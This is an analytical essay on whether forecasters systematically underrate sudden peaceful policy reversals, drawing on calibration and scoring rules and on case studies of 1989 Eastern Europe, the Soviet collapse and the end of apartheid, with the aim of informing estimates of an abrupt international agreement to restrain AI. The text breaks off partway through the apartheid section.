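# Whether and why forecasters underrate sudden peaceful reversals of state policy

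## What counts as a sudden peaceful reversal, and what it means to underrate one

A sudden peaceful reversal occurs when a state or group of states abandons, within a few years, a policy it had defended for a decade or more, without conquest or civil war forcing the change. Several large ones took place in the twentieth century. European states gave up most of their overseas empires between 1945 and 1975, the dates *Decolonization* (Jansen and Osterhammel, 2017) gives for the process. Communist governments across Eastern Europe fell in 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. South Africa's white minority government legalized its main opponent, the African National Congress, in February 1990, and apartheid, the system of racial rule in force since 1948, ended with the election of April 1994. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and by 1996 developed countries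 had stopped nearly all production of chlorofluorocarbons, the best known of the industrial gases that destroy ozone.

Many observers expected each of these policies to last much longer than it did. Some people conclude from this that forecasters generally underrate reversals, meaning that the probabilities they assign are lower, on average, than the rate at which reversals happen. Anyone estimating the probability of an abrupt international agreement to restrain AI has to decide whether to raise that estimate because of this conclusion.

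### Where the definition draws its lines

An entrenched policy is one that a state has defended for at least ten years. Forecasters would also like to know how rarely such policies change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) offer a usable range in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. For their study of forecasts up to 25 years ahead, they chose matters on which between 5% and 25% of cases change over 25 years, including national borders and nuclear-weapon status.

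A reversal counts as peaceful if its cause was peaceful, even if many people died during it. The end of apartheid qualifies because it was negotiated, although thousands of South Africans died in political violence between 1990 and 1994. Decolonization produced more than fifty new nations in two decades, according to Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, some after an orderly handover and others after long and bloody struggles. Ghana's independence in 1957 counts as a peaceful reversal, but Algeria's in 1962 does not, because it followed nearly eight years of war. Decolonization as a whole spanned thirty years, but a colonial power often changed its policy on a single colony within a few years, so individual cases can still count as sudden.

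The ozone case fits least neatly. Governments had permitted a profitable industry that damaged the ozone layer, and several in Europe had resisted binding cuts, but none had a doctrine in favour of destroying it. That is a policy, but a softer one than minority rule or one-party government, and presumably easier to drop.

### Surprise, low odds, and odds that were too low

People who say that nobody saw a reversal coming may mean that it was a surprise, that experts gave it a low probability, or that this probability was too low. Only the last is underrating, and the other two do not imply it.

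If a forecaster gives each of 100 entrenched policies a 5% chance of reversal within ten years, and five are reversed, the forecaster made no mistake, because the share of policies reversed matched the forecast. Each of the five reversals still comes as a shock, since each was unlikely, and each may well prompt a book about how experts missed it.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 5% of the events given a 5% probability happen, about 30% of those given 30%, and so on. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single reversal cannot show whether a forecaster was well calibrated.

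Luck also makes underrating harder to detect. If all 100 forecasts of 5% are right and the policies are independent, there is still about a one in eight chance that eight or more will be reversed. The chance of ten or more is about 3%, which is low enough to reasonably suspect that the forecasts were too low. Independence is also a generous assumption. The communist governments of Eastern Europe depended on Soviet support, and they fell within months of each other after losing it. Six reversals with the same cause are not much more evidence of underrating than one.

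A surprise is still evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives every entrenched policy a 2% chance of reversal in a given period and a rival gives 10%. A reversal is five times as likely if the rival is right, so it shifts the odds between them by a factor of five. Each policy that survives the period shifts the odds back by a factor of 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, so it takes about nineteen survivals to cancel one reversal. Someone who has read four accounts of famous reversals, and nothing about the entrenched policies that survived, has seen only the evidence that favours the rival.

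Showing that a forecaster gave a reversal low odds is hard. An essay that calls a regime stable contains no probability, and its author might have meant a 1% or a 20% chance of change. Even a precise probability for a unique event cannot be checked by itself. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply by Tetlock and colleagues to commentators on the long-range study, points out that nobody knows how close the world came to an Iranian bomb, which the best forecasters had thought quite likely but which did not happen.

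### What a fair test needs

Showing that forecasters underrated an event requires numerical, dated forecasts written down beforehand, because people's memories of their own forecasts are unreliable. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) describes a study that began in 1972, when Israeli students gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of President Nixon's trip to China and fifteen of his trip to Moscow, such as a meeting with Mao or a joint space programme. Weeks or months later, the same students were asked without warning to recall their numbers. About three quarters tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to things they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months.

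This is hindsight bias, on which *Hindsight bias* (2012) counts more than 800 scholarly papers. Professionals show it too. Collins's summary of Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* notes that many experts claimed to have given actual outcomes higher probabilities than they had. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence observes that analysts rarely appear, or allow themselves to appear, very surprised by events they follow.

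An error in this direction hides underrating. In the Nixon study, 10% of the outcomes that students had given no chance happened, as far as the students knew, as did 16% of those they had put at around 5%. When the students recalled their forecasts, these misses largely disappeared, and hardly any outcome they remembered putting below 30% seemed to have happened.

A forecast also needs a deadline and wording that leaves nothing to argue about later. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that vague wording makes many old long-range forecasts hard or impossible to score. Tetlock and colleagues apply a "clairvoyance test", which requires that someone who could see the future be able to answer the question without asking what it means. "Apartheid will collapse" fails this test, while "South Africa will hold a national election open to adults of all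 races before 1 January 1995" passes or comes close. The deadline is needed because a prediction that a regime will fall some day can never be proved wrong.

Leaving out the cases where nothing happened can make a bad forecaster look better than a good one. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes, with a standard deviation of 1, and compared two forecasters. One used all the information available in advance about each outcome. The other grossly exaggerated, adding 2.5 to each of the first one's forecasts. Over all the outcomes, the good forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the exaggerator's was 2.51. Over only the largest 5% of outcomes, the good forecaster's average error was 1.35 and the exaggerator's was 1.16. The effect appears when outcomes are hard to predict and disappears when they are easy, so it is a problem for studies of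 political upheavals, which are hard to predict.

Hindsight selection, the practice of judging forecasters only on events that happened, makes sound forecasts of rare events look too low. The remedy is to group cases by forecast instead of by outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) illustrates this with financial crises, taking the years for which a forecaster gave a crisis a 10% chance and checking whether a crisis came in about a tenth of them. For reversals, that means taking every policy that forecasters gave a 5% chance of sudden peaceful reversal and counting how many were reversed that way.

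The choice of which policies to include in the collection determines the base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable cases, called the reference class. Between 1988 and 2013, India, Pakistan and North Korea openly declared themselves nuclear powers for the first time. That is 1.5% of roughly 200 states. Tetlock and colleagues thought it pointless to count Iceland and Fiji, and in 1988 asked only about 21 plausible candidates, which gives a rate of 14%. Both figures are correct, but a forecast of 5% would look too high beside the first and too low beside the second. A fair test therefore also needs its list of cases drawn up before anyone knows the outcomes, because someone who picks the cases afterwards can determine the result.

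### From a yearly rate to a deadline

Forecasts come with different deadlines, and comparing them takes a common unit. The usual one is the yearly rate: the chance that a reversal happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the yearly rate is f and stays the same, the policy survives one year with probability 1 − f and survives T years with probability (1 − f)^T. The chance of a reversal at some point within T years is whatever remains:

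1 − (1 − f)^T

At a yearly rate of 2%, the chance of a reversal is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%, over five years, 18.3% over ten and 39.7% over 25. Adding up the yearly figures gives 10%, 20% and 50%. This is nearly right over five years but badly wrong over 25, because it counts the chance of reversing a policy that has already been reversed. The opposite mistake is to use the yearly figure for the whole period. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war. Averaging the years gives 1% for the century, but the formula gives 63.4%.

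The formula can also convert a probability over many years into a yearly one. Nine of the forty border questions in the long-range study ended in a change within 25 years, a yearly rate of about 1%. The study's range for slow-moving matters, 5% to 25% over 25 years, is equivalent to 0.2% to 1.1% a year. A policy with a 2% chance of reversal each year is therefore too changeable to count as slow-moving, although it sounds close to permanent.

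All of this assumes a constant rate. If the rate varies, each year needs its own factor, and the chance of reversal becomes 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − f_T). This is probably closer to how governments behave. A regime may face a tiny risk for thirty years and a very large one in the year its patron withdraws, so even an accurate yearly rate from the quiet years can be useless for predicting the next year.

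### Two ways to score a forecast

A score puts a number on the distance between a probability and what happened. The older of the two in common use comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a way of marking weather forecasts that would give forecasters no reason to write down anything except what they believed. For a yes-or-no event the Brier score is now usually

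(f − x)²

where f is the probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier himself added up the errors on "yes" and on "no", so his own scale ran to 2.) The logarithmic score is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it does not. Zero is again perfect, but there is no upper limit.

If a forecaster gives a reversal a 2% chance and it happens, the Brier score is (0.02 − 1)², or 0.9604, almost the maximum. The logarithmic score is −ln(0.02), or 3.91. If the policy survives, both scores are close to zero.

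| Forecast | Brier, reversal happens | Brier, no reversal | Log, reversal happens | Log, no reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | infinite | 0 |
| 2% | 0.9604 | 0.0004 | 3.91 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters can expect their best result by stating the probabilities they believe (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

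The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters a good deal for rare events. Suppose ten of 100 policies fall. A forecaster who gave each policy a 10% chance of falling gets an average Brier score of 0.090. One who gave each a 2% chance gets 0.096, which is only 7% worse even though the forecast was too low by a factor of five. Their average logarithmic scores are 0.325 and 0.409, a gap of 26%. A third forecaster, who gave every policy a 0% chance, gets a Brier score of only 0.100 but an infinite logarithmic penalty. In practice researchers soften that penalty. Tetlock and colleagues, for example, changed every 0 to 0.01 before they took logarithms.

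A good average Brier score therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster rates reversals correctly, because always predicting no change scores quite well when few policies change. Underrating is easier to see by comparing the average forecast with the share of policies that were reversed, which is how it is defined. The second forecaster's average forecast was 2%, while 10% of the policies were reversed.

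## Hidden opposition: Eastern Europe in 1989 and the breakup of the Soviet Union

At the start of 1989, communist parties ruled Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania, all members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. By the end of the year they had lost control of events in all six, and two years later the Soviet Union split into fifteen states. People who think experts underrate sudden change cite this case more than any other. Few experts had given numerical probabilities, so nobody can score most of their forecasts. The reasons the change was hard to foresee are better understood, and the best-known explanation is that millions of people had hidden their opposition.

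### How a hated regime can look safe

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) tries to explain why revolutions that look inevitable afterwards surprise even the people who make them. He distinguishes a private preference, the position someone would take in a secret ballot, from a public preference, the position they declare. Preference falsification is a gap between the two caused by social or political pressure. Someone who dislikes the government and keeps quiet loses self-respect. Someone who speaks out faces a penalty, perhaps losing a job or going to prison, but the penalty shrinks as more people speak out. No one person's stance decides who governs, so in the model each person weighs only these personal consequences and ignores the merits of a revolution.

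Put political positions on a line from 0, full support for the government, to 1, full support for the opposition. Someone whose private position is x sides publicly with the opposition if

F(S) + N(x) ≥ f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

S is the share of people expected to back the opposition. F is the reward for being a known opponent, f is the reward for being a known supporter, and each grows with the size of its camp. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which grows as a person's public position gets closer to their private one.

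Suppose that the reward for joining each camp equals its size, and that the satisfaction of honesty equals how close a person's public and private positions are. The condition becomes S + x ≥ (1 − S) + (1 − x), which reduces to S ≥ 1 − x. The person's threshold is therefore 1 − x, the share of people who must have joined before that person does. A fairly strong opponent, with x = 0.8, joins once 20% of people have joined, and someone with x = 0.5 waits for half.

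Two years later, in *Now out of Never* (1991), he applied the theory to Eastern Europe. His illustration there is a society of ten people, each making up a tenth of the population, with these thresholds in per cent:

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The first person protests whatever anyone else does. That makes an opposition of 10%, but the next two people need 20% before they join, so it stops at one. A visitor would see one protester and nine apparently loyal citizens. Now suppose an official insults the second person, whose threshold drops from 20% to 10%. She joins, which raises the opposition to 20%. That is enough for the third person, who raises it to 30%, which is enough for the fourth. The cascade continues until nine of the ten are in opposition, all but the last person, who needs 100%.

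A second society might have thresholds of 0, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. It looks exactly like the first, with one protester and nine loyal citizens. The same insult lowers the second person's threshold to 10 and she joins, but the protest stops there because the third person needs 30% and sees only 20%. Average discontent is also a poor guide. If the other nine people all had a threshold of 20, they would be far readier to protest on average than the people in either society, yet there would still be only one protester. To tell these societies apart, an observer would need to know nearly every member's threshold, which the members themselves may not know.

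Kuran also measures this with what he calls revolutionary potential, the share of the population that an upheaval would move minus the share that would have to move first to set it off. Several of his examples begin with no visible opposition. In one, half the people must come to believe in the opposition before it can grow, and it then settles at 80%, so the potential is 0.3. In another, 15% is enough and everyone ends up joining, so the potential is 0.85. A fifth of the people in that society privately hold the most extreme opposition view, but none of them shows it.

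His main historical evidence is Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left the country, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who would replace him, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would put down the unrest. As late as that December, Khomeini's lieutenants were looking for a country to take him in when his French visa ran out. Most politically significant Iranians had rushed to join the Shah's new party a few years before, and many said after the revolution that they had resented it.

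Such testimony is weak evidence, since anyone who had served the Shah had good reason to claim a secret dislike of him. Kuran himself notes that people who switch late tend to backdate their change of heart, which makes the old regime look weaker in retrospect than it was. The evidence for Eastern Europe is better, because some people were measuring private opinion there before 1989. The Czechoslovak government ran polls and printed the results in a restricted bulletin that was "not even for your friends and acquaintances", according to a note in *Now out of Never*. Another note cites surveys, published in 1983, of how people in five East European countries would have voted if they could. The dislike was therefore partly visible, but outsiders could not measure how many people would act on it, or how many others would have to act first.

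### What the intelligence agencies forecast

American intelligence agencies wrote regular joint estimates on the Soviet bloc. *The Authoritarian Wager* (Slantchev and Matush, 2016) reports that in May 1988, eighteen months before the Berlin Wall opened, the agencies saw a remote to low chance that East European communists would face a serious threat to their rule within five years.

*At Cold War's End*, a declassified CIA collection, includes several later papers. In September 1989 the agency's Soviet analysts wrote that, unless the Soviet government stabilized its finances and moved to a market economy, the country would probably head for revolution, a hard-right takeover or "Ottomanization", a slow imperial decline in which territories leave one by one. They seem to have been considering a period of a decade or more, and they thought anarchy highly unlikely.

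The joint estimate of November 1989 used information up to the 21st, twelve days after the Wall opened. Most analysts expected Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since 1985, to carry on reforming without mass repression, and considered him relatively secure for the next two years. They thought a mix of concessions and warnings would probably blunt the drive for secession in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. They considered a violent crackdown a less likely alternative. Other outcomes seemed to them "far less likely" than either, including a social revolution in which many non-Russian republics might break away amid a long civil war. The CIA's deputy director for intelligence dissented, seeing a significant chance that Gorbachev would progressively lose control within the two years.

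A year later, in November 1990, the analysts were much gloomier. They wrote that "the Soviet Union as we have known it is finished", and this time they gave odds for four scenarios over the next year. They put deterioration short of anarchy at "close to even", and anarchy, military intervention in politics, and substantial progress towards a new system at "1 in 5 or less" each. They considered a coup much less likely than other kinds of military intervention.

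| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 1988 | Serious challenges to communist rule in Eastern Europe within five years: remote to low | Six governments gave way by December 1989 |
| Nov. 1989 | Gorbachev relatively secure for two years | He survived a coup in August 1991 and resigned that December |
| Nov. 1989 | Breakaway of many republics within two years: far less likely than the main scenarios | All but Russia and Kazakhstan had declared independence by November 1991 |
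| Nov. 1990 | Gorbachev probably still president in a year | He was, with about seven weeks left |
| Nov. 1990 | Coup within a year: much less than 1 in 5 | Hard-liners attempted one in August 1991 |
| Nov. 1990 | No republic likely to be officially independent within a year | Three were by September 1991 |

These forecasts are hard to score because "1 in 5 or less" covers both 20% and 2%, and the analysts warned that the scenarios could overlap. If hard-liners sending tanks into Moscow counts as military intervention, the Brier score could be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.96. The union dissolved within fourteen months without a war between its main republics, which none of the four scenarios describes. The analysts had considered a breakdown in talks between Moscow and the large Slavic republics, but expected it to end in a "probably violent" confrontation.

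They did admit their mistakes. In 1989 they wrote that they had underestimated how quickly the turmoil would develop, and in 1990 that they had overstated the regime's ability to contain the republics. Both errors are in the direction we would expect if forecasters underrate sudden reversals. But they concern one country and one crisis, so they provide little more evidence than a single error would.

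Defenders of the agencies have a case. *The CIA Vindicated*, in The National Interest, points out that the 1985 estimate forecast five years of stability and the Soviet Union lasted six. In April 1991, the CIA's Soviet analysts also warned that the security chiefs were preparing to use force, which they did four months later. The agencies understood that the system was failing, but they did not expect it to collapse so quickly or with so little violence.

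### What scholars forecast, and the few who expected collapse

Academic specialists also mostly expected continuity. Few gave probabilities, except to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who was then collecting expert forecasts. Severyn Bialer, a leading American scholar of Soviet politics, wrote with Joan Afferica in the winter of 1982–83 that the Soviet Union would not face a true systemic crisis during the next decade. Jeane Kirkpatrick, later an American ambassador to the United Nations, had argued in 1979 that communist systems could not evolve by their own efforts. *Explaining the Unexpected* (Walters and Howard 2014) compares scholarship around the upheavals of 1989 with scholarship around the Arab uprisings of 2011. It criticizes fashions in the discipline for leaving scholars badly prepared to explain the events, but does not blame scholars for failing to predict them.

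Some specialists did forecast upheaval. Slantchev and Matush describe analysts who had noticed economic stagnation and worsening social conditions since the late 1970s and expected popular revolts and political crises by the mid-1980s. Most of them assumed that the governments would put the revolts down, as they had in East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Poland in 1981.

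The Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik made the best-known forecast of the Soviet collapse in his 1969 essay *Will the Soviet Union Survive until 1984?* He expected a long war with China to break up the country in the first half of the 1980s, with the non-Russian nations leaving. He was about seven years early, which is very good for a forecast made twenty-two years ahead. He was right that the nations would leave, but the war never happened. The American sociologist Randall Collins did better on the cause. He argued in the 1980s that the Soviet Union had overextended itself and would lose its empire, but he expected this to take decades, which was too slow.

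Neither forecast is strong evidence that others should have seen the collapse coming. Critics had been predicting the end of Soviet power since 1917, and these two stand out in hindsight because they came closest.

### Leipzig

Between 17 February and 15 March 1990 the Allensbach Institute, a West German polling organization, asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. According to *Now out of Never*, roughly three quarters said that it had taken them completely by surprise, and only about one in twenty had expected it. Most of the rest had expected something of the kind, but not so fast. The real share of surprised East Germans was probably higher, since people tend to misremember having foreseen what happened. However, the answers don't distinguish surprise at the size of the crowds from surprise that the police did not shoot, which limits their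 use here.

The crowds are well documented, especially in Leipzig, where people gathered after the Monday peace prayers at St Nicholas' Church. About 1,200 came on 4 September 1989, according to the Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*. Three weeks later, according to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *September 25, 1989*, about 5,000 marched along the city's ring road, and the police, apparently caught off guard, let them. On 9 October about 70,000 marched past thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen who had orders to be ready but did not intervene. Within weeks the marches drew several hundred thousand.

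The political scientist Susanne Lohmann, in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, studied 42 of these Monday demonstrations, held between 1989 and 1991. Her mechanism differs a little from the ten-person example, where other people's protest makes one's own safer. In an informational cascade, their protest changes what one believes, in this case by revealing how bad the regime was. A march moves opinion when it is much bigger than expected, so even a huge one may not if everybody expected it. Ordinary citizens also shift opinion more than known dissidents, who would have turned up anyway.

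Lohmann found that the demonstrations came in five cycles, whereas in the ten-person example no one who joins ever leaves. Growth from 1,200 to 70,000 demonstrators in five weeks fits a cascade. But each Monday people also saw that the state had held back again. Falling fear of the police would produce the same growth, so we cannot separate the two explanations from turnout figures alone. Timothy Garton Ash, a historian who had stood in the crowds of 1989, later wrote in The New York Review of Books that scholars had learned much about high politics in that period but little new about why ordinary people came out.

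### Crowds or Gorbachev

The historian Mark Kramer, in *The Demise of the Soviet Bloc*, thinks the change by 1989 was that the Soviet Union was no longer willing to suppress opposition in Eastern Europe. Opposition had already been intense for decades almost everywhere in the region, and people had risen or organized in 1953, 1956, 1968 and 1980–81. Soviet troops ended each of those movements except the last, which the Polish government ended in 1981 under Soviet pressure.

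That change came late. In April 1985 Gorbachev insisted on extending the Warsaw Pact by thirty years, although some East European officials wanted a shorter term, and he spoke in private of defending "socialist gains", the phrase his predecessors had used to justify invasion. He later claimed that in 1985 he had told the East European leaders that Soviet troops would no longer rescue them. The transcripts contradict him, and Kramer concludes that he was projecting a later view back onto that year.

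In the spring of 1989 the Soviet Politburo decided not to intervene militarily in Eastern Europe, whatever happened to the governments there. It kept the decision secret, even from the East European leaders, for fear of demoralizing them. For the rest of that year, only a small group of men in Moscow knew the most important fact about the region's future. Even a forecaster who knew every Leipzig resident's threshold for joining a protest would have lacked it.

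Kramer still gives the crowds some credit. Because the decision was secret, people who marched that autumn remembered earlier Soviet invasions and had to reckon with another. His account fits the threshold model fairly well, since a lower risk of repression lowers everybody's threshold at once. If each threshold in the first ten-person society falls by ten points, the second and third people join the first, and the cascade runs until all ten have joined. In 1989 Kuran had already attributed the French and Iranian revolutions largely to governments that had relaxed their repression, but he took the relaxation as given. If relaxation is what sets off a revolution, forecasters need to predict the ruler's decision, and a theory of citizens' thresholds is little help with that.

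Slantchev and Matush press this objection further. They point out that every cascade starts small, and a government with loyal police can disperse a small protest. They also doubt that the loss of Soviet backing forced governments to give in. East German and Czechoslovak security forces broke up demonstrations when ordered to and might well have continued, but Slantchev and Matush think the governments chose to stop.

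One model explains why a ruler might choose to stop repressing political activity. Supporters of a regime are usually passive because it survives without their help, while opponents get nothing unless they act. Repression of all political activity makes supporters even more passive. If it is too mild to stop determined opponents as well, the ruler may do better to drop it, so that supporters feel threatened and come out to defend the regime. This is risky because the ruler doesn't know how many people are on each side. Depending on the numbers, the ruler may recover authority, lose office peacefully or end up in a civil war.

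The evidence for 1989 seems to favour a simpler explanation than the bet. Kramer describes hard-line leaders who lost their will when they realized, to their horror, that no Soviet help would come, which reads more like despair than strategy. In both accounts, outsiders were surprised less by the crowds than by governments that could have fired on them and did not, and this is the most important point for forecasting. The contrast with China's leaders, who had sent the army against protesters that June, was obvious at the time.

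### The Soviet breakup fits less well

Hidden opinion explains less about the end of the Soviet Union, because the opposition was public by November 1990. Non-communists governed Moscow, Leningrad and several republics, most republics had declared sovereignty, and Boris Yeltsin, the leader of the Russian republic, was far ahead of Gorbachev in opinion polls. CIA analysts could read all of this in the newspapers. It was still uncertain how a handful of leaders would bargain and whether the army would step in.

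Opinion in Ukraine moved fast even though voters had no need to hide it. In March 1991 about 70% of Ukrainian voters voted to preserve a reformed union, and in December about 90% voted for independence. The questions differed, and many who voted yes in March also wanted far more autonomy, so the shift was smaller than it looks. But both votes were secret ballots, which by Kuran's definition record private preferences. The failed coup in August had evidently changed what people wanted, or what they thought possible, and no survey of hidden opinion in March would have found the December majority.

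### Where governments did use force

Romania was the violent exception in 1989. Nicolae Ceaușescu's government ordered its forces to fire on demonstrators, the army changed sides, and more than 1,000 people died before and after his fall. In the Soviet Union, troops killed about twenty people at a demonstration in Tbilisi, the Georgian capital, in April 1989, and well over a hundred when they entered Baku, in Azerbaijan, in January 1990. In Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, they killed fourteen civilians in January 1991 while seizing the television tower. Armenians and Azerbaijanis had been fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh since 1988, and after the breakup the fighting became a full-scale war that killed tens of thousands.

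The reversals still count as peaceful under the definition used here, because neither conquest nor civil war caused them. The killings do weaken the idea that Gorbachev had ruled out force altogether. He firmly refused to intervene in Eastern Europe, but at home Soviet troops fired on crowds several times. The shootings in Vilnius did not stop the independence movement, and by September 1991 all three Baltic states had joined the United Nations.

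### What hidden opposition implies for a forecast

Kuran accepts that his theory explains surprises after they happen and never gives a date, but he denies that this is a defect. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, he argues that nobody can know in advance which event will set off a cascade. His example is Mohamed Bouazizi, the Tunisian street vendor whose self-immolation started the Arab uprisings of 2011. Dozens of others had done the same without effect, but someone filmed this one. He says poverty and repression also matter, since without them there would be no hidden opposition, but many countries have both and no revolution. In the abstract of *Now out of Never*, he predicts that revolutions will keep taking the world by surprise.

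Hidden opposition can make a reversal surprising without causing forecasters to underrate its probability. Forecasters who know that some calm-looking regimes are brittle, but not which ones, can still give them all a sensible average probability of reversal. Forecasters underrate reversals when they mistake the public's silence for support.

An example with made-up numbers shows how large the error could be. Suppose a quarter of quiet regimes are brittle, with an 8% chance of falling in any given year, and the rest are sturdy, with a 0.5% chance. A quiet regime picked at random then has a 2.4% chance of falling in the next year and about an 18% chance of falling in the next ten. (A constant 2.4% a year would give 21% over ten years, but the brittle regimes tend to fall first.) A forecaster who thinks every quiet regime is sturdy would say 0.5% and 5%, too low by a factor of nearly five for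 the next year and between three and four for the decade.

*Wenn Du gehst, geh ich auch!*, a simulation study, suggests that citizens themselves make this kind of mistake. Its artificial societies systematically underestimated the potential for political change when their members had low mobility. Nobody has measured how much of this simulated result carries over to professional analysts.

A forecaster most needs to know what share of quiet regimes are brittle, and the theory does not provide that figure. Finding it would require counting every regime that looked calm in some past year, including the many that stayed calm. The list would include Iran in 1977 and East Germany in 1988, but also North Korea in every year since its founding.

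## Secret talks and a leader's change of course: the end of apartheid

The South African government hid its dealings with its main enemy, the African National Congress (ANC), for years, whereas the Soviet leadership hid its decision not to send troops into Eastern Europe for a few months. Under apartheid the governing National Party denied the black majority a vote for parliament. In 1960 it banned the ANC, which then took up arms. In the 1980s Nelson Mandela, the ANC's best-known leader, was still serving the life sentence he had received for sabotage in 1964, and the government said publicly that it would not negotiate with the ANC until the ANC gave up violence. In February 1990 it legalized the ANC without requiring it to do so.

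### Meetings in prison and abroad

In 1984 the exiled ANC asked the mediator H. W. van der Merwe to help it meet the government unofficially, as he recounts in *Facilitation and Mediation in South Africa*. That year a government official also met the ANC secretly in Zambia at his minister's request, according to *Trekking Outward* (Savage, 2014). Hamill (2020), in a history of the decision to legalize the ANC, dates the secret contacts with Mandela from November 1985.

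The justice minister, Kobie Coetsee, handled the talks with Mandela at first. Both Coetsee and the National Intelligence Service bugged Mandela's prison conversations, according to The Conversation's *Book reveals new surprising nuggets about Nelson Mandela's last years in jail*. From May 1988 Mandela met a team led by the service's head, Niël Barnard. The officials pressed him to drop the armed struggle, his support for sanctions and the demand for one person, one vote, and he refused. Sowetan's *Secret talks that led apartheid state, Struggle stalwarts to table* (2021) quotes him arguing that majority rule and internal peace were "like the two sides of a single coin". The officials therefore knew his minimum terms, and that he wanted a settlement, well before the public did.

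Savage identified 167 meetings between South Africans and the exiled ANC from 1983 to 1990, rising from four in 1983 to 39 in 1989. Some were public, such as the July 1987 meeting in Senegal between the ANC and a large group of mostly Afrikaner politicians, writers and academics. An organizer's account of it appeared in the Los Angeles Times' *Myths Die in Afrikaner-ANC Talks*. Others were secret, including seven meetings in England between Afrikaner academics and ANC leaders, the first in November 1987. In May 1989 one of those academics, Willie Esterhuyse, met the ANC's Thabo Mbeki in London to prepare for that September's talks in Switzerland between the ANC and South Africa's intelligence service.

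### What a newspaper reader could know

Much about the secret talks leaked. In November 1987 *Mandela meets Coetsee* (1987), in the Mail & Guardian (then the Weekly Mail), reported at least two meetings between the imprisoned Nelson Mandela and the minister Kobie Coetsee. In July 1989 President P. W. Botha received Mandela and poured his tea, which the South African History Archive (2010) calls a gesture unfathomable under apartheid. A month later the Mail & Guardian's *Kobie's months of secret Mandela meetings* (1989) described more than a dozen long meetings going back to 1986. On 26 January 1990 the paper's *The inside story of Mandela's peace plans* (1990) summarized the letters between Mandela and the presidency.

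Secrecy is therefore a good explanation for why outsiders missed the change in 1986 but a poor one for January 1990, when the leaks had already revealed the talks, though not their result. The August 1989 article's conclusion that the government had no clear strategy for dealing with Mandela was probably true.

Secret talks, like hidden opposition, need not lead forecasters to underrate the chance of a reversal. Forecasters make that mistake when they treat official denials as evidence that a government will not negotiate. A government about to negotiate and one that never will are both likely to deny it, so a denial should hardly change the odds. Knowing about the talks should not have raised the odds much either. Hamill thinks that Botha, who had authorized the contacts, would never have followed them through, because he feared the ANC's mass support and believed the security forces could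 hold out.

### De Klerk's reputation

After Botha had a stroke in January 1989, F. W. de Klerk took over the party in February and the presidency in September. He had been the most conservative of the four candidates for the leadership. As a minister he had defended segregated schools and residential areas, and in eleven years in government he had sponsored no well-known reform. In the September election campaign he attacked a liberal party for wanting to talk to the ANC.

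His actions then began to suggest the opposite. Within weeks he had allowed a huge opposition rally in Cape Town and released several of Mandela's fellow prisoners. Fallon (2010) reports in *FW de Klerk* that on 2 February 1990 the world's press was in Cape Town expecting the biggest story of the year. Yet de Klerk's brother Willem, who had attended one of the secret meetings in England, had been advising people not to expect anything very radical.

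In *Address by the State President, Mr FW de Klerk* (1990), de Klerk legalized the ANC, the smaller Pan Africanist Congress and the Communist Party, promised to free Mandela unconditionally, and named universal franchise among the aims of negotiation. Mandela left prison nine days later.

De Klerk's campaign speeches against negotiating could have been sincere, because he learned the full details of the secret talks only when he became president. Some accounts also say that he planned to release Mandela before legalizing the ANC, but gave way because Mandela insisted on having a legal organization to return to. If so, even a forecaster who knew de Klerk's intentions in September 1989 would have been wrong about what he would do.

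Hamill groups de Klerk with de Gaulle, Nixon and Begin, leaders who could break with the past because conservatives trusted them. A hard-line record makes a leader less likely to want a reversal but more likely to succeed at one, and forecasters in 1989 gave weight only to the first effect. This argument is easy to overstate, because the list leaves out leaders whom conservatives trusted and who never reversed course.

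### Debt, sanctions and the Berlin Wall

The government's position had worsened since 1984, when a new constitution gave parliamentary chambers to the Coloured (mixed-race) and Indian minorities but nothing to the black majority. The exclusion set off the longest uprising in the country's history. Foreign governments expected Botha to announce reforms in August 1985, but he gave a defiant speech instead. The currency collapsed, and foreign banks refused to renew South Africa's loans.

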